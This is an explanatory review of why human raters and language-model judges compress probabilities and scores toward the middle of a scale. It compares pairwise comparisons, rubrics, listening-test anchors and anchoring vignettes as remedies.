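People tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied this in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Some of the tasks had a correct answer that followed from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a hidden bag is red with a probability of 70%, and that a clue which is right 70% of the time says it is red. The chance that the bag is red is then

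0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%

In tasks like this, people usually give an answer closer to 50% than the correct one. Enke and Graeber also asked participants how sure they were that the correct answer was within a narrow window around their own. The less sure participants were, the closer their answers were pulled toward 50%, and this held across the whole range of certainty. The same pattern appeared when participants estimated the chances of economic outcomes such as stock returns.

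Enke and Graeber also made some problems harder, for example by replacing plain numbers with algebraic expressions. Participants became less sure, and their answers became more compressed. This suggests that difficulty causes some of the pull toward the middle, and that it isn't just a habit of certain people. They leave open whether noise in people's thinking compresses the answers directly or whether people move toward the middle because they know they might be wrong. Bayesian shrinkage and random guessing on some problems would both produce compression.

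Noisy judgments can look overconfident too. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. Suppose equal numbers of events have true probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A forecaster reports the true value half of the time, 40 points too much a quarter of the time and 40 points too little a quarter of the time. Reports can't go below 10% or above 90%.

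| | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average report when this is the true probability | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| How often the event happens when this is the report | 22% | 43% | 50% | 57% | 78% |

In the first row, events with a true probability of 90% get an average report of 80%, which is closer to the middle of the scale, so the forecaster looks underconfident. In the second row, events the forecaster puts at 90% happen only 78% of the time, so the same forecaster looks overconfident.

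Studies of language models generally group answers by stated confidence, as in the second row. Random error alone would make models look overconfident in such an analysis. But it can't explain all of the clustering near the top of the scale, because random errors go in both directions and don't raise average stated confidence far above average accuracy. In Cacioli's study of seven small models, 91.7% of reports were at least 95, so the average was at least 0.917 × 95 = 87. Most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right.

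Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give probabilities closer to 0 or 1 for things they regard as knowable than for things they regard as a matter of chance. For example, someone could look up the answer to a trivia question, while next month's stock prices depend partly on luck. Language models may have picked up the same habit from human writing, in which case they would use the ends of the scale more for trivia than for forecasts. However, the finding about people is not evidence that models do this.

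### Do language models hedge their forecasts?

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, say that they do. Their system uses several AI agents that search the news and estimate the probability of an event. A supervisor agent then looks into their disagreements, and a final formula pushes the combined forecast p away from 50%:

new forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This is called *extremizing*. With a = 1, nothing changes. Alur and colleagues used a = √3 (about 1.73), a value that earlier researchers had proposed for combining forecasts.

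| Original forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After extremizing | 50% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 98% |

Whether extremizing helps depends on how often the events happen. If events forecast at 80% happen 92% of the time, extremizing corrects the forecasts almost perfectly. If they happen 80% of the time, it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174.

On one set of questions from ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting test, extremizing improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. A value of a fitted to a different set of questions also improved the score, to 0.1104, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of a. Random error alone can't explain the improvement, because it would have made the forecasts too extreme for their accuracy, as in the second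 row of the table for noisy forecasters, and extremizing would have made them worse.

Averaging is another possible explanation. If four agents forecast 95% and a fifth misreads an article and forecasts 15%, their mean is 79%, even if none of them hedged. Alur and colleagues also extremized the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and found that a = 1.72 worked best, almost exactly the value they used for their own system. The best value for their system was higher, at 2.27, so the language model may have hedged as well, but much of the benefit of extremizing could come from offsetting the effect of combining forecasts.

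The two examples of hedging in the paper are mild. In one, OpenAI's o3 model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. It had estimated that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was a sensible forecast. In the other, o3 lowered its forecast that a swimming record would not be broken that month from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknowns. With the Paris Olympics about to begin, some caution was reasonable. Both examples are much milder than the paper's own illustration of the problem, in which an event with a true probability of 85% gets a forecast of 60%.

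Alur and colleagues think hedging probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they didn't test this. The same kind of training is also suspected of causing the opposite error, overconfidence when models answer questions. Explaining both errors would require showing why the training pushes confidence up in one task and toward the middle in the other.

A bold forecaster can also score well on one set of questions by luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a hidden coin toss that decides whether every event in a set has a probability of 2/3 or 1/3. Before the toss, the right forecast for each event is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A forecaster who says 2/3 for everything scores 0.22 if the toss goes one way and 0.33 if it goes the other. This forecaster does worse on average but beats the 50% forecast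 half of the time. The outcomes of real questions from the same month can also share causes, such as a rise in the stock market, so extremizing needs to be tested on question sets from different periods.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula, again with a = √3, to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. This loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign of the earlier improvement. The two tests used different models, questions and ways of producing forecasts, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

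There is little evidence that language models in general pull their forecasts toward 50%. The best evidence is an improvement in one system that combined several forecasts, but that improvement did not carry over to GPT-5.1.

Questions with more than two possible outcomes could provide a better test, because a pull toward 50% makes their probabilities add up to more than 100%. If four outcomes each have a true probability of 25% and a model moves every forecast halfway toward 50%, it gives each outcome 37.5%, for a total of 150%. Extremizing with a = √3 would lower each forecast to about 29% and the total to about 117%, removing almost nine tenths of the squared error in the total.

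Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of error was large in GPT-5.1's forecasts, with an average squared error of 0.22, but extremizing reduced it by only 5%. They also asked the model how likely each event was not to happen. A steady pull toward 50% would still leave the two forecasts adding up to 100%, as 60% and 40% do. But the forecasts often didn't add up, and extremizing increased that error by 61%. Averaging ten runs reduced it by 76% and improved the Brier score by 6.6%. For this model, random variation from one forecast to the next seems to be a bigger problem than a shared pull toward the middle.

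## Do pairwise comparisons avoid the problem?

Asking which of two items is better removes much of the compression in ratings, because a rater who compresses the scale can still put two items in the right order. But people misremember the first item while they look at the second, and random mistakes compress the scores fitted to their choices. Style also influences AI judges more when they compare items than when they rate items one at a time.

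The case for comparisons is simple. If a rater's impressions follow the line c + s × quality, the difference between two items is

(c + s × q_A) − (c + s × q_B) = s × (q_A − q_B)

When a rater compares two items, the offset c cancels, and the rater chooses the better item as long as the slope s is positive. A harsh rater with a slope of 0.5 and a lenient one with a slope of 1 will therefore choose the same item, even if they disagree about what a 4 means. Compression that comes only from how people use numbers disappears because raters don't assign any. Compression in memory or perception cancels only if it affects both items equally, which it often doesn't.

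### Misremembering the first item

In *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011) showed people a horizontal bar for one second, then a blank screen for one second, then a second bar that stayed visible until they said which was longer. On about half of the trials, the bars were the same length, though participants weren't told this. People called the first bar longer about 60% of the time when the identical bars were the shortest in the set, but only 28% of the time when they were the longest. The remembered length of the first bar seems to have shifted toward the average, so people remembered short bars as longer than they were and long bars as shorter.

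Another group saw shorter bars, so lengths near the bottom of the original set were now near the top of theirs. The pattern moved with the set, as expected if people rely on the average of what they have seen.

The Bayesian account of shrinkage explains why the pull doesn't cancel. By the time people compare the bars, their impression of the first is noisier, so they shrink it more. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the compression slopes for the first and second items. If both items have quality q and the set has mean m, then

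estimate of first − estimate of second = (λ₁ − λ₂) × (q − m)

This is zero only when the slopes are equal or the items are average. Take a set with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 10 for the first item and 5 for the second. The slopes are then 0.5 and 0.8, and the average estimates are:

| True values (first, second) | Estimate of first | Estimate of second | Seems better |
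|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 50 | 56 | Second |
| 20, 20 | 30 | 24 | First |
| 60, 55 | 50 | 52 | Second (wrong) |
| 55, 60 | 47.5 | 56 | Second (right) |

In another experiment, Ashourian and Loewenstein made the first bar harder to remember by having people memorize a sequence of four colours between the two bars on a random half of the trials. The share of "first is longer" answers fell by about 63 percentage points from the shortest bars to the longest on these trials, compared with 19 points on the others. While looking at the first bar, people couldn't know whether colours would follow, so the extra pull must have arisen later. The researchers take this as support for Bayesian inference at the moment of recall or comparison. It would also fit people forgetting the first bar and substituting one from an earlier trial.

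Later experiments with tones found the same bias. In Raviv, Ahissar and Loewenstein (2012), *How Recent History Affects Perception*, people heard two short tones about a second apart and said which was higher. For the same difference in pitch, they were right 92% of the time when the pull widened the apparent gap and 51% when it narrowed it. The most recent trials had the most influence. The bias persisted even though people saw a smiling or sad face as feedback after every answer. *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* likewise found that the type of feedback made no difference to the bias.

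The pull toward the average can reverse which position has the advantage. Raviv, Lieder and colleagues (2014), in *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, had people compare a fixed 1000 Hz tone with others. When the other tone could be higher or lower, people were right 84.4% of the time if the fixed tone came first and 76.2% if it came second. When the other tone was always higher, the figures were 75.5% and 83.9%. In the first case the fixed tone is at the average, so the memory of it doesn't shift. In the second case the average is higher, so the memory of the fixed tone drifts up toward the other tone, making the two harder to tell apart.

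Someone who reads two long answers in sequence may have a similar problem, although none of these experiments used text. The second answer would have an advantage when both are excellent, and the first would when both are poor. These errors could cancel out over a dataset, so a developer who found that first answers win half the time might wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter. It would be better to check pairs of excellent answers separately from pairs of poor ones.

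Showing each pair in both orders also helps. In the table, the item worth 60 seems 2 points worse than the item worth 55 when it comes first and 8.5 points better when it comes second. The average is a lead of 3.25 points, which is smaller than the true lead of 5 but in the right direction. Letting raters reread the first answer should also reduce the problem, because they would rely less on memory. A language model has both answers in its input and doesn't have to remember the first in the same way, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) lists sensitivity to order among the known problems of AI judges.

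### Scores in units of noise

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, write the Bradley–Terry model with its noise made explicit:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B) / σ))

A larger σ means more random choices. We can estimate only the ratio (q_A − q_B) / σ from the choices, so the usual version sets σ to 1 and measures quality in units of choice noise. If two groups of raters see the same quality gap of 2, but σ is 1 for one group and 2 for the other, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1. More noise therefore shrinks the gaps between fitted scores, just as a low slope shrinks the gaps between ratings.

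Careless mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped at random. If a share P of raters truly prefer A, the share of labels that favour A is

0.9 × P + 0.1 × (1 − P) = 0.8 × P + 0.1

This has the same form as the equation for people who misremember past events when judging probabilities. The fitted gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

| True preference for A | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
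|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the labels | 58% | 70% | 82% | 89% |
| True gap | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Fitted gap | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 2.11 |

The flips shrink the smallest gap by a fifth and the largest by more than half. No pair can have a fitted gap above 2.20, because even a unanimous preference shows up as 90%. The order stays the same, but the top of the scale is crowded, much as ratings are near a ceiling. If raters make more mistakes on legal questions than on coding questions, the rewards for legal answers will be more compressed.

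These units also make it easy to exaggerate the benefits of comparing. In *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge assessed hypotheses written by 15 language models. Average scores on a 1–5 scale fell within bands less than a point wide, while scores fitted to comparisons ran from about 1290 to 1654. These spreads can't be compared directly because their units differ. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 364 points would mean winning about 89% of the time. Which method separates the models better depends on how large each spread is relative to its own margin of error.

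### How ties and grades bring the scale back

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" form a rating scale for differences, and raters can compress it like any other scale.

Zhong and colleagues' judge had five possible verdicts. A "significantly better" answer received a full win, a "better" one 0.75 of a win, and a tie half a win. If a cautious judge never uses the strongest verdict, the better answer gets at most 0.75 of a win, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of at most log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, however good the answer is. These win values are guesses, as are the values in reward model losses that use graded preferences.

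Ties cause a milder version of the same problem, because raters differ in how close two answers must be before they call them equal. The Davidson model, which Zhong and colleagues also use, adds a parameter θ for this tendency. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the proportions

e^(r_A) : θ × e^((r_A + r_B) / 2) : e^(r_B)

For a true gap of 2, two judges who differ only in θ would answer as follows:

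| | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap if a tie counts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive judge, θ = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.31 |
| Hesitant judge, θ = 4 | 38% | 56% | 5% | 0.69 |

Counting ties as half-wins compresses the gap for both judges, and compresses it more for the hesitant one. But A wins 7.4 times as often as B for both judges, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, the true gap. Estimating θ from the data recovers this gap, provided that judges with different habits each get their own θ. Learned thresholds serve a similar purpose for grades.

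### Do people judge better when they compare?

Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, who either gave a number for each item or said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

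| | Areas of circles | Spelling mistakes | Ages in photographs | Distances between cities | Pitch of piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when comparing | 6% | 40% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Errors when giving numbers | 18% | 46% | 17% | 46% | 31% |
| Median time when comparing | 98 s | 144 s | 31 s | 84 s | 66 s |
| Median time when giving numbers | 181 s | 525 s | 70 s | 305 s | 134 s |

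In every case, people were more accurate when they compared items than when they put a number on each. If they compared items by first putting a number on each, the two methods should have produced similar errors, so they probably judge the difference more directly. The times cover whole tasks, and people who compared may have given fewer answers, so the time saved per answer could be smaller than it looks.

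*Best–worst scaling* collects several comparisons at once. A rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, which settles five of the six possible pairs. An item's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used best–worst scaling and a 9-point rating scale to measure how positive 3,207 English words and phrases are. They collected the same number of annotations with each method, split them randomly in half, and compared the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. But each best–worst annotation involves reading four terms and making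 two choices, so the same number of annotations doesn't mean the same amount of work.

The advantage was largest for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. When workers rated the same term twice, they gave a different answer 37% of the time, and those answers differed by 1.27 points on average. A ranking that changes with the choice of raters can't be very accurate, although agreement between halves doesn't prove that the scores are accurate.

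Best–worst scores have a distortion of their own. Suppose raters make no mistakes and each group of four is a random draw from a large set. An item that beats a share u of the set is the best of its group with probability u³ and the worst with probability (1 − u)³, so

score = u³ − (1 − u)³

The score depends only on rank. A word in the middle of the set scores 0. Adding enough weak words that it beats 75% of the set raises its score to 0.41, although the word hasn't changed. In range–frequency theory, raters who follow only rank make a similar error, but here the scoring arithmetic causes it. Raters' random mistakes would restore some information about the distance between words, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model.

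### Do the two formats give the same answer?

An early study of AI feedback suggested that pairwise comparisons often don't avoid the problem. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The ratings implied a different verdict from the choice for 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5.

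These figures sound like people contradicting themselves most of the time, but the details are less dramatic:

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in only one format | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the inconsistency comes from pairs that were tied in only one format. But even when both formats produced a winner, people's verdicts matched only about two thirds of the time. Overall, ratings and choices matched on 40.6% of pairs, not far above the 33% expected by chance given how common each verdict was. Some of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between annotators, and some may come from attending to different things in each format. In one example, annotators preferred a dense answer to a dull one in a direct comparison, but penalized it for its density when rating it alone.

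Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks directly with answers from a stronger model, they preferred randomly picked answers 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the choices model's picks 45.1%. But when people rated the answers singly, the ratings model did slightly better, gaining 5 points over random picking, compared with 4.3 for the choices model. So a test that uses one format may favour models trained on that format, and comparing the two formats requires some outside measure of quality.

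### AI judges see more but are easier to distract

AI judges often give two answers the same score even when they can tell the answers apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways, by scoring each answer alone from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores were tied for 59.8% of pairs, while the comparisons were tied for 3.9%. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%.

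When two answers received the same score but the reference labels marked one as better, comparing them directly nearly always produced a winner, and the choice was right 78.5% of the time. The judge therefore had much of the information needed to tell the answers apart, but this was missing from its scores, which took only about 20 different values. The overall figures were raised by including 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer among the 7,000. Comparing also did not always help when the judge had to choose among four answers on a limited budget.

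Ranking a large collection is a different task, and the evidence there is mixed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an experiment by Raina and Gales on the difficulty of 658 reading questions, in which GPT-3.5's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.404 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.183 for its separate ratings. But Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found no advantage for comparisons when GPT-4o-mini judged the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.42 for ratings and 0.41 for Elo scores based on comparisons.

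The ratings were badly compressed, with 97% between 6 and 8. A cut-off of 6 therefore rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the same cut-off on the Elo scores rejected 66.4%. Part of this difference is artificial, because the researchers stretched the Elo scores to run from 1 to 10. When they moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the correct share of all 11,513 scored submissions, the ratings agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. Pairwise comparisons had made the cut-off of 6 more useful but hadn't ordered the papers any better. Rejecting every paper would have been more accurate than either method.

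Small, irrelevant differences also affect comparisons more than they affect separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues recorded the preferences of four open models on pairs of answers. They then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewriting changed the model's preference in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers and about 9% when it scored them separately from 1 to 7.

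A judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its preference, so the lower figure could reflect insensitivity rather than good judgment. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. The researchers told judges to consider only whether answers followed formatting rules, which a program could check. Making the rule-breaking answers more assertive sharply reduced accuracy for comparisons but hardly changed it for separate scores, especially when the answer broke only one or two of its three rules.

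When two answers followed the rules equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. The low tie rate that helped Landesberg's judge is a fault here, because a judge that has to pick a winner between two such answers will pick on style. Tripathi and colleagues excluded GPT models and tested only three kinds of distraction, so newer judges may be less susceptible. With two Llama 3 models, the same study also found circular preferences in 8% to 11% of cases, where A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. If C also beats A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them gives all three answers the same score.

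### Which format wins?

Raters have tended to agree more when they use pairwise comparisons or best–worst scaling than when they score items separately, especially when the items are close. But separate scoring is less vulnerable to distraction, at least with AI judges.

The information in each judgment depends on how noisy it is. A choice between two items can carry at most one bit, while a 9-point rating can carry up to log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits and a best–worst answer with 12 possible outcomes up to log₂ 12 = 3.6. Ratings carry much less than their limit when they are noisy or bunched together. Shah and colleagues estimated true values from five people's answers in each format and rescaled both sets of estimates to the same range. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numerical answers. For spelling mistakes, where each comparison was only slightly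 more accurate than each numerical answer, the error was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with numerical answers. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Ratings are better for showing how good an item is, but only if raters use the scale consistently. Comparisons can't show this because they leave the zero point undefined. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, point out that a system could fail completely without anyone noticing, because the judge may be comparing one bad answer with another. They suggest grading answers until one is good enough, then using it as the standard for comparisons. This gives the comparisons a fixed reference point, but someone still has to decide what "good enough" means.

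## Do anchors help raters use the whole scale?

Anchors can make raters agree more about what the points on a scale mean, and they help researchers see how raters differ. There is much less evidence that they make people or AI judges use more of the scale. A drawback is that ratings tend to drift toward whatever anchor the rater sees.

### Four kinds of anchor

| Anchor | Example | What it should fix |
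|---|---|---|
| Labelled end points | 0 means "bad" and 100 means "excellent" | The meaning of the two ends |
| Described levels (a rubric) | 4 means "correct, but leaves out a step" | The meaning of every point |
| Scored examples | A sample answer shown with its score of 2 | The meaning of some points, and the range to expect |
| Hidden reference items | An item of known quality mixed in with the rest | The range raters have in mind, and a common item for comparing raters |

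Labelled end points are the oldest and most common kind of anchor. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) say that these labels help but are often not enough. They also discuss a method in which people choose their own end points, for example by naming their most liberal and most conservative friends and placing themselves between the two. Someone whose friends are all moderates ends up with a much shorter scale than someone who has a few radical friends.

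### Hidden references in listening tests

Audio engineers combine several kinds of anchor in a test called MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"). The rules are in the International Telecommunication Union's standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

The listener can play the original recording, labelled as the reference, at any time. The listener switches freely between unlabelled versions and scores each one from 0 to 100, on a scale with five labels from "bad" to "excellent". A test of eight audio systems has 11 unlabelled versions: one from each system, a hidden copy of the original, and two muffled copies, one without the frequencies above 3.5 kHz and one without those above 7 kHz. Researchers exclude listeners who score the hidden original below 90, or the 7 kHz copy above 90, on more than 15% of the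 recordings.

The standard treats compression as a warning sign. Ideally, scores run from 20 to 80, and if most systems score between 80 and 100, the test may be invalid. Likely causes of such high scores include inexperienced listeners and recordings that don't expose the systems' flaws. Any new anchor should lead listeners to use more of the scale than the standard anchors do, without changing how the systems rank. But the ITU warns researchers not to use additional anchors to rescale results from different tests.

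An experiment in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (Zieliński, 2015) supports that warning. Zieliński muffled a jazz-rock recording to different degrees to make two sets of 11 versions. Both sets contained the original, the two standard anchors and three other shared versions. The remaining five were fairly clear in one set and very muffled in the other. Each of 120 listeners rated one set. The same 7 kHz anchor scored 27.3 points higher in the more muffled set than in the clearer one.

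Range–frequency theory, in which a rating depends partly on an item's position in the range and partly on its rank, fits this result well. The best and worst versions were the same in both sets, so the anchor's range position didn't change. Its rank did. It was third from the bottom in the clearer set, a rank position of 0.2, and eighth from the bottom in the other, a rank position of 0.7. If scores run from 0 to 100 and a is the weight on range, the predicted shift is

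100 × (1 − a) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 50 × (1 − a)

A shift of 27.3 points implies that a is about 0.45, so listeners gave rank and range roughly equal weight. The two extremes fixed the ends of the scale, but the middle anchor's rating shifted with the ratings around it. Listeners didn't know it was an anchor, so they had no reason to treat it differently.

These listeners were new to such tests, while the standard recommends experienced ones. Zieliński suspected that people line up the on-screen sliders at even distances, but showing one slider at a time made no difference. The verbal labels don't seem to be the main cause either. *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests* (2025), a conference paper on more than 120 novice listeners, compared scales with and without labels and found that an uneven mix of good and bad recordings distorted the scale more than the labels did.

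### Changing the other systems

Many speech researchers use a simpler test without reference recordings, in which listeners rate one sample at a time from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi, whose listeners stretched their ratings when the weaker systems were missing, cut the number of systems in four steps. They kept roughly the better half each time:

| Systems in the test | 187 | 93 | 46 | 23 | 11 |
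|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per system | 304 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 384 |
| Largest fall in a system's score | – | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.28 |
| Significant differences among the top 11 (55 pairs) | 2 | 11 | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Correlation of the top 11's scores with their original scores | – | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Scores for some systems fell by about a point even in the test with 93 systems. At the same time, listeners became better at separating the top 11. Extra ratings can't explain the first increase, from 2 significant pairs to 11, because each system had fewer ratings than before. Some of the increase may come from the correction for multiple comparisons, which can be stricter in a test with more systems.

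Adding better systems has the opposite effect. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study that retested three systems from a 2013 speech synthesis competition alongside four modern ones. The old systems kept their order but lost a full point each, and a significant difference between two of them disappeared. This may be why scores for the speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, though those tests also used different listeners and sentences.

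Adding a system to a test doesn't always change the other systems' scores much. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) added a strong competitor and a second copy of an existing system to a test of Hindi speech. The three original systems' scores moved by less than two points, and the two copies scored 69.0 and 68.5.

### When the reference is no longer the best

A labelled reference shows listeners what the top of the scale should sound like. This works badly if some of the systems are as good as the reference. Varadhan and colleagues collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. In some of the tests, they included the human original among the other versions without telling listeners which one it was.

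| | Best system | Human original | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, original labelled | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi, original only hidden | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |
| Tamil, original labelled | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| Tamil, original only hidden | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |

In direct comparisons on a scale from −3 to +3, listeners slightly preferred the best Tamil system to the human original (by 0.24), and the best Hindi system was only 0.10 behind the original. The large gaps in the standard test were therefore misleading. Much of the change came from the hidden original, which scored lower when listeners had no labelled copy to match it to.

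The rule for discarding listeners can make this worse. Anyone who thinks a synthetic voice sounds better than the human one may score the human one below 90 and be dropped. When Varadhan and colleagues applied stricter versions of the rule, the human voice's score rose and the synthetic voices' scores fell, although the order stayed the same. The way the standard training introduces the anchors may also affect how novices score them, as *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) suggests.

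In Hindi, the low anchor was the recording with frequencies above 3.5 kHz removed. It scored 70.8, higher than all three systems, probably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm. For Tamil, the researchers built a much worse anchor, with flattened pitch, slow speech and wrong words. It scored 20.1, but the best system still scored only 71.4. They conclude that a poor anchor hardly affects the other scores. However, each language had only one of these low anchors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the anchor from that of the language.

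They also tried a detailed rubric. Listeners counted mispronunciations, odd pauses and other faults, and rated qualities such as liveliness. A formula then combined these into an overall score. The standard deviation of the scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. In Tamil, the distance between the bad anchor and the human original also shrank, from 65 points to 50, so listeners were using less of the scale. But the gap between the best system and one of the weaker ones stayed at about 6.4 points, so it grew from a third of a standard deviation to four fifths. The rubric made it easier to tell systems apart without reducing compression. Combining many small judgments would reduce the spread somewhat anyway, because one listener's quirks partly cancel out.

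### Anchoring vignettes

Surveys that ask people to rate themselves have a harder problem, because no two people rate the same item. Residents of Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, yet they report the most illness. King and colleagues proposed also asking everyone to rate the same few imaginary people, using short descriptions they call *anchoring vignettes*.

One of their examples asks how much say people have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them, from 1 (no say) to 5 (unlimited say). All the imaginary people lack clean water. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Jane could vote for a party that promises to help, but is sure that it will lose. Alison supports a candidate who has made the same promise and looks certain to win. Suppose that two respondents, Ana and Ben, answer as follows:

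| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both rate themselves 3, but Ana thinks she has more say than Jane, and Ben thinks he has less. The adjusted score depends only on where the self-rating falls among the vignettes. It is 1 if the self-rating is below Moses, 2 if it is level with him, 3 if it is between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 if it is above Alison. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses three vignettes in this way to turn a 5-point scale into a 7-point one.

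The adjustment uses only the order of the ratings, so it can also undo compression. If a cautious person rates the three vignettes 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 3 and 5, the adjustment loses no information. But if that person rates Jane, Alison and themselves all 3, the adjusted score could be 4, 5 or 6.

The method can change a study's conclusion. In the original research, citizens of a nondemocratic country rated their own political influence higher than citizens of a democracy rated theirs, but *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* notes that this result proved spurious after the correction.

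The anchoring vignette method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people in the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each description as the same level of the quality being rated, apart from random error. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014) points out in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* that an obese character could break the second assumption if people in poor countries see obesity as a sign of having enough to eat and people in rich countries see it as a health risk.

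Checking whether people put the vignettes in the expected order is the easiest test, but a weak one. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, studied people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. The average ratings of the five mobility vignettes were in the right order at every site. But a stricter test, of whether different groups perceive the same distances between vignettes, showed that these distances differed between countries. With about 9,000 people for each topic, such a test can detect differences too small to matter.

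To test response consistency, Hirve and colleagues assessed health independently at three sites by timing people's walking, measuring their grip and testing their memory. They used the results to estimate where people drew the lines between categories when rating themselves, then compared those lines with the ones people used for the vignettes. The lines differed, and the researchers decided not to adjust self-ratings across countries. The test relies on the measures capturing everything relevant about health, so gaps in them could also have contributed to the mismatch.

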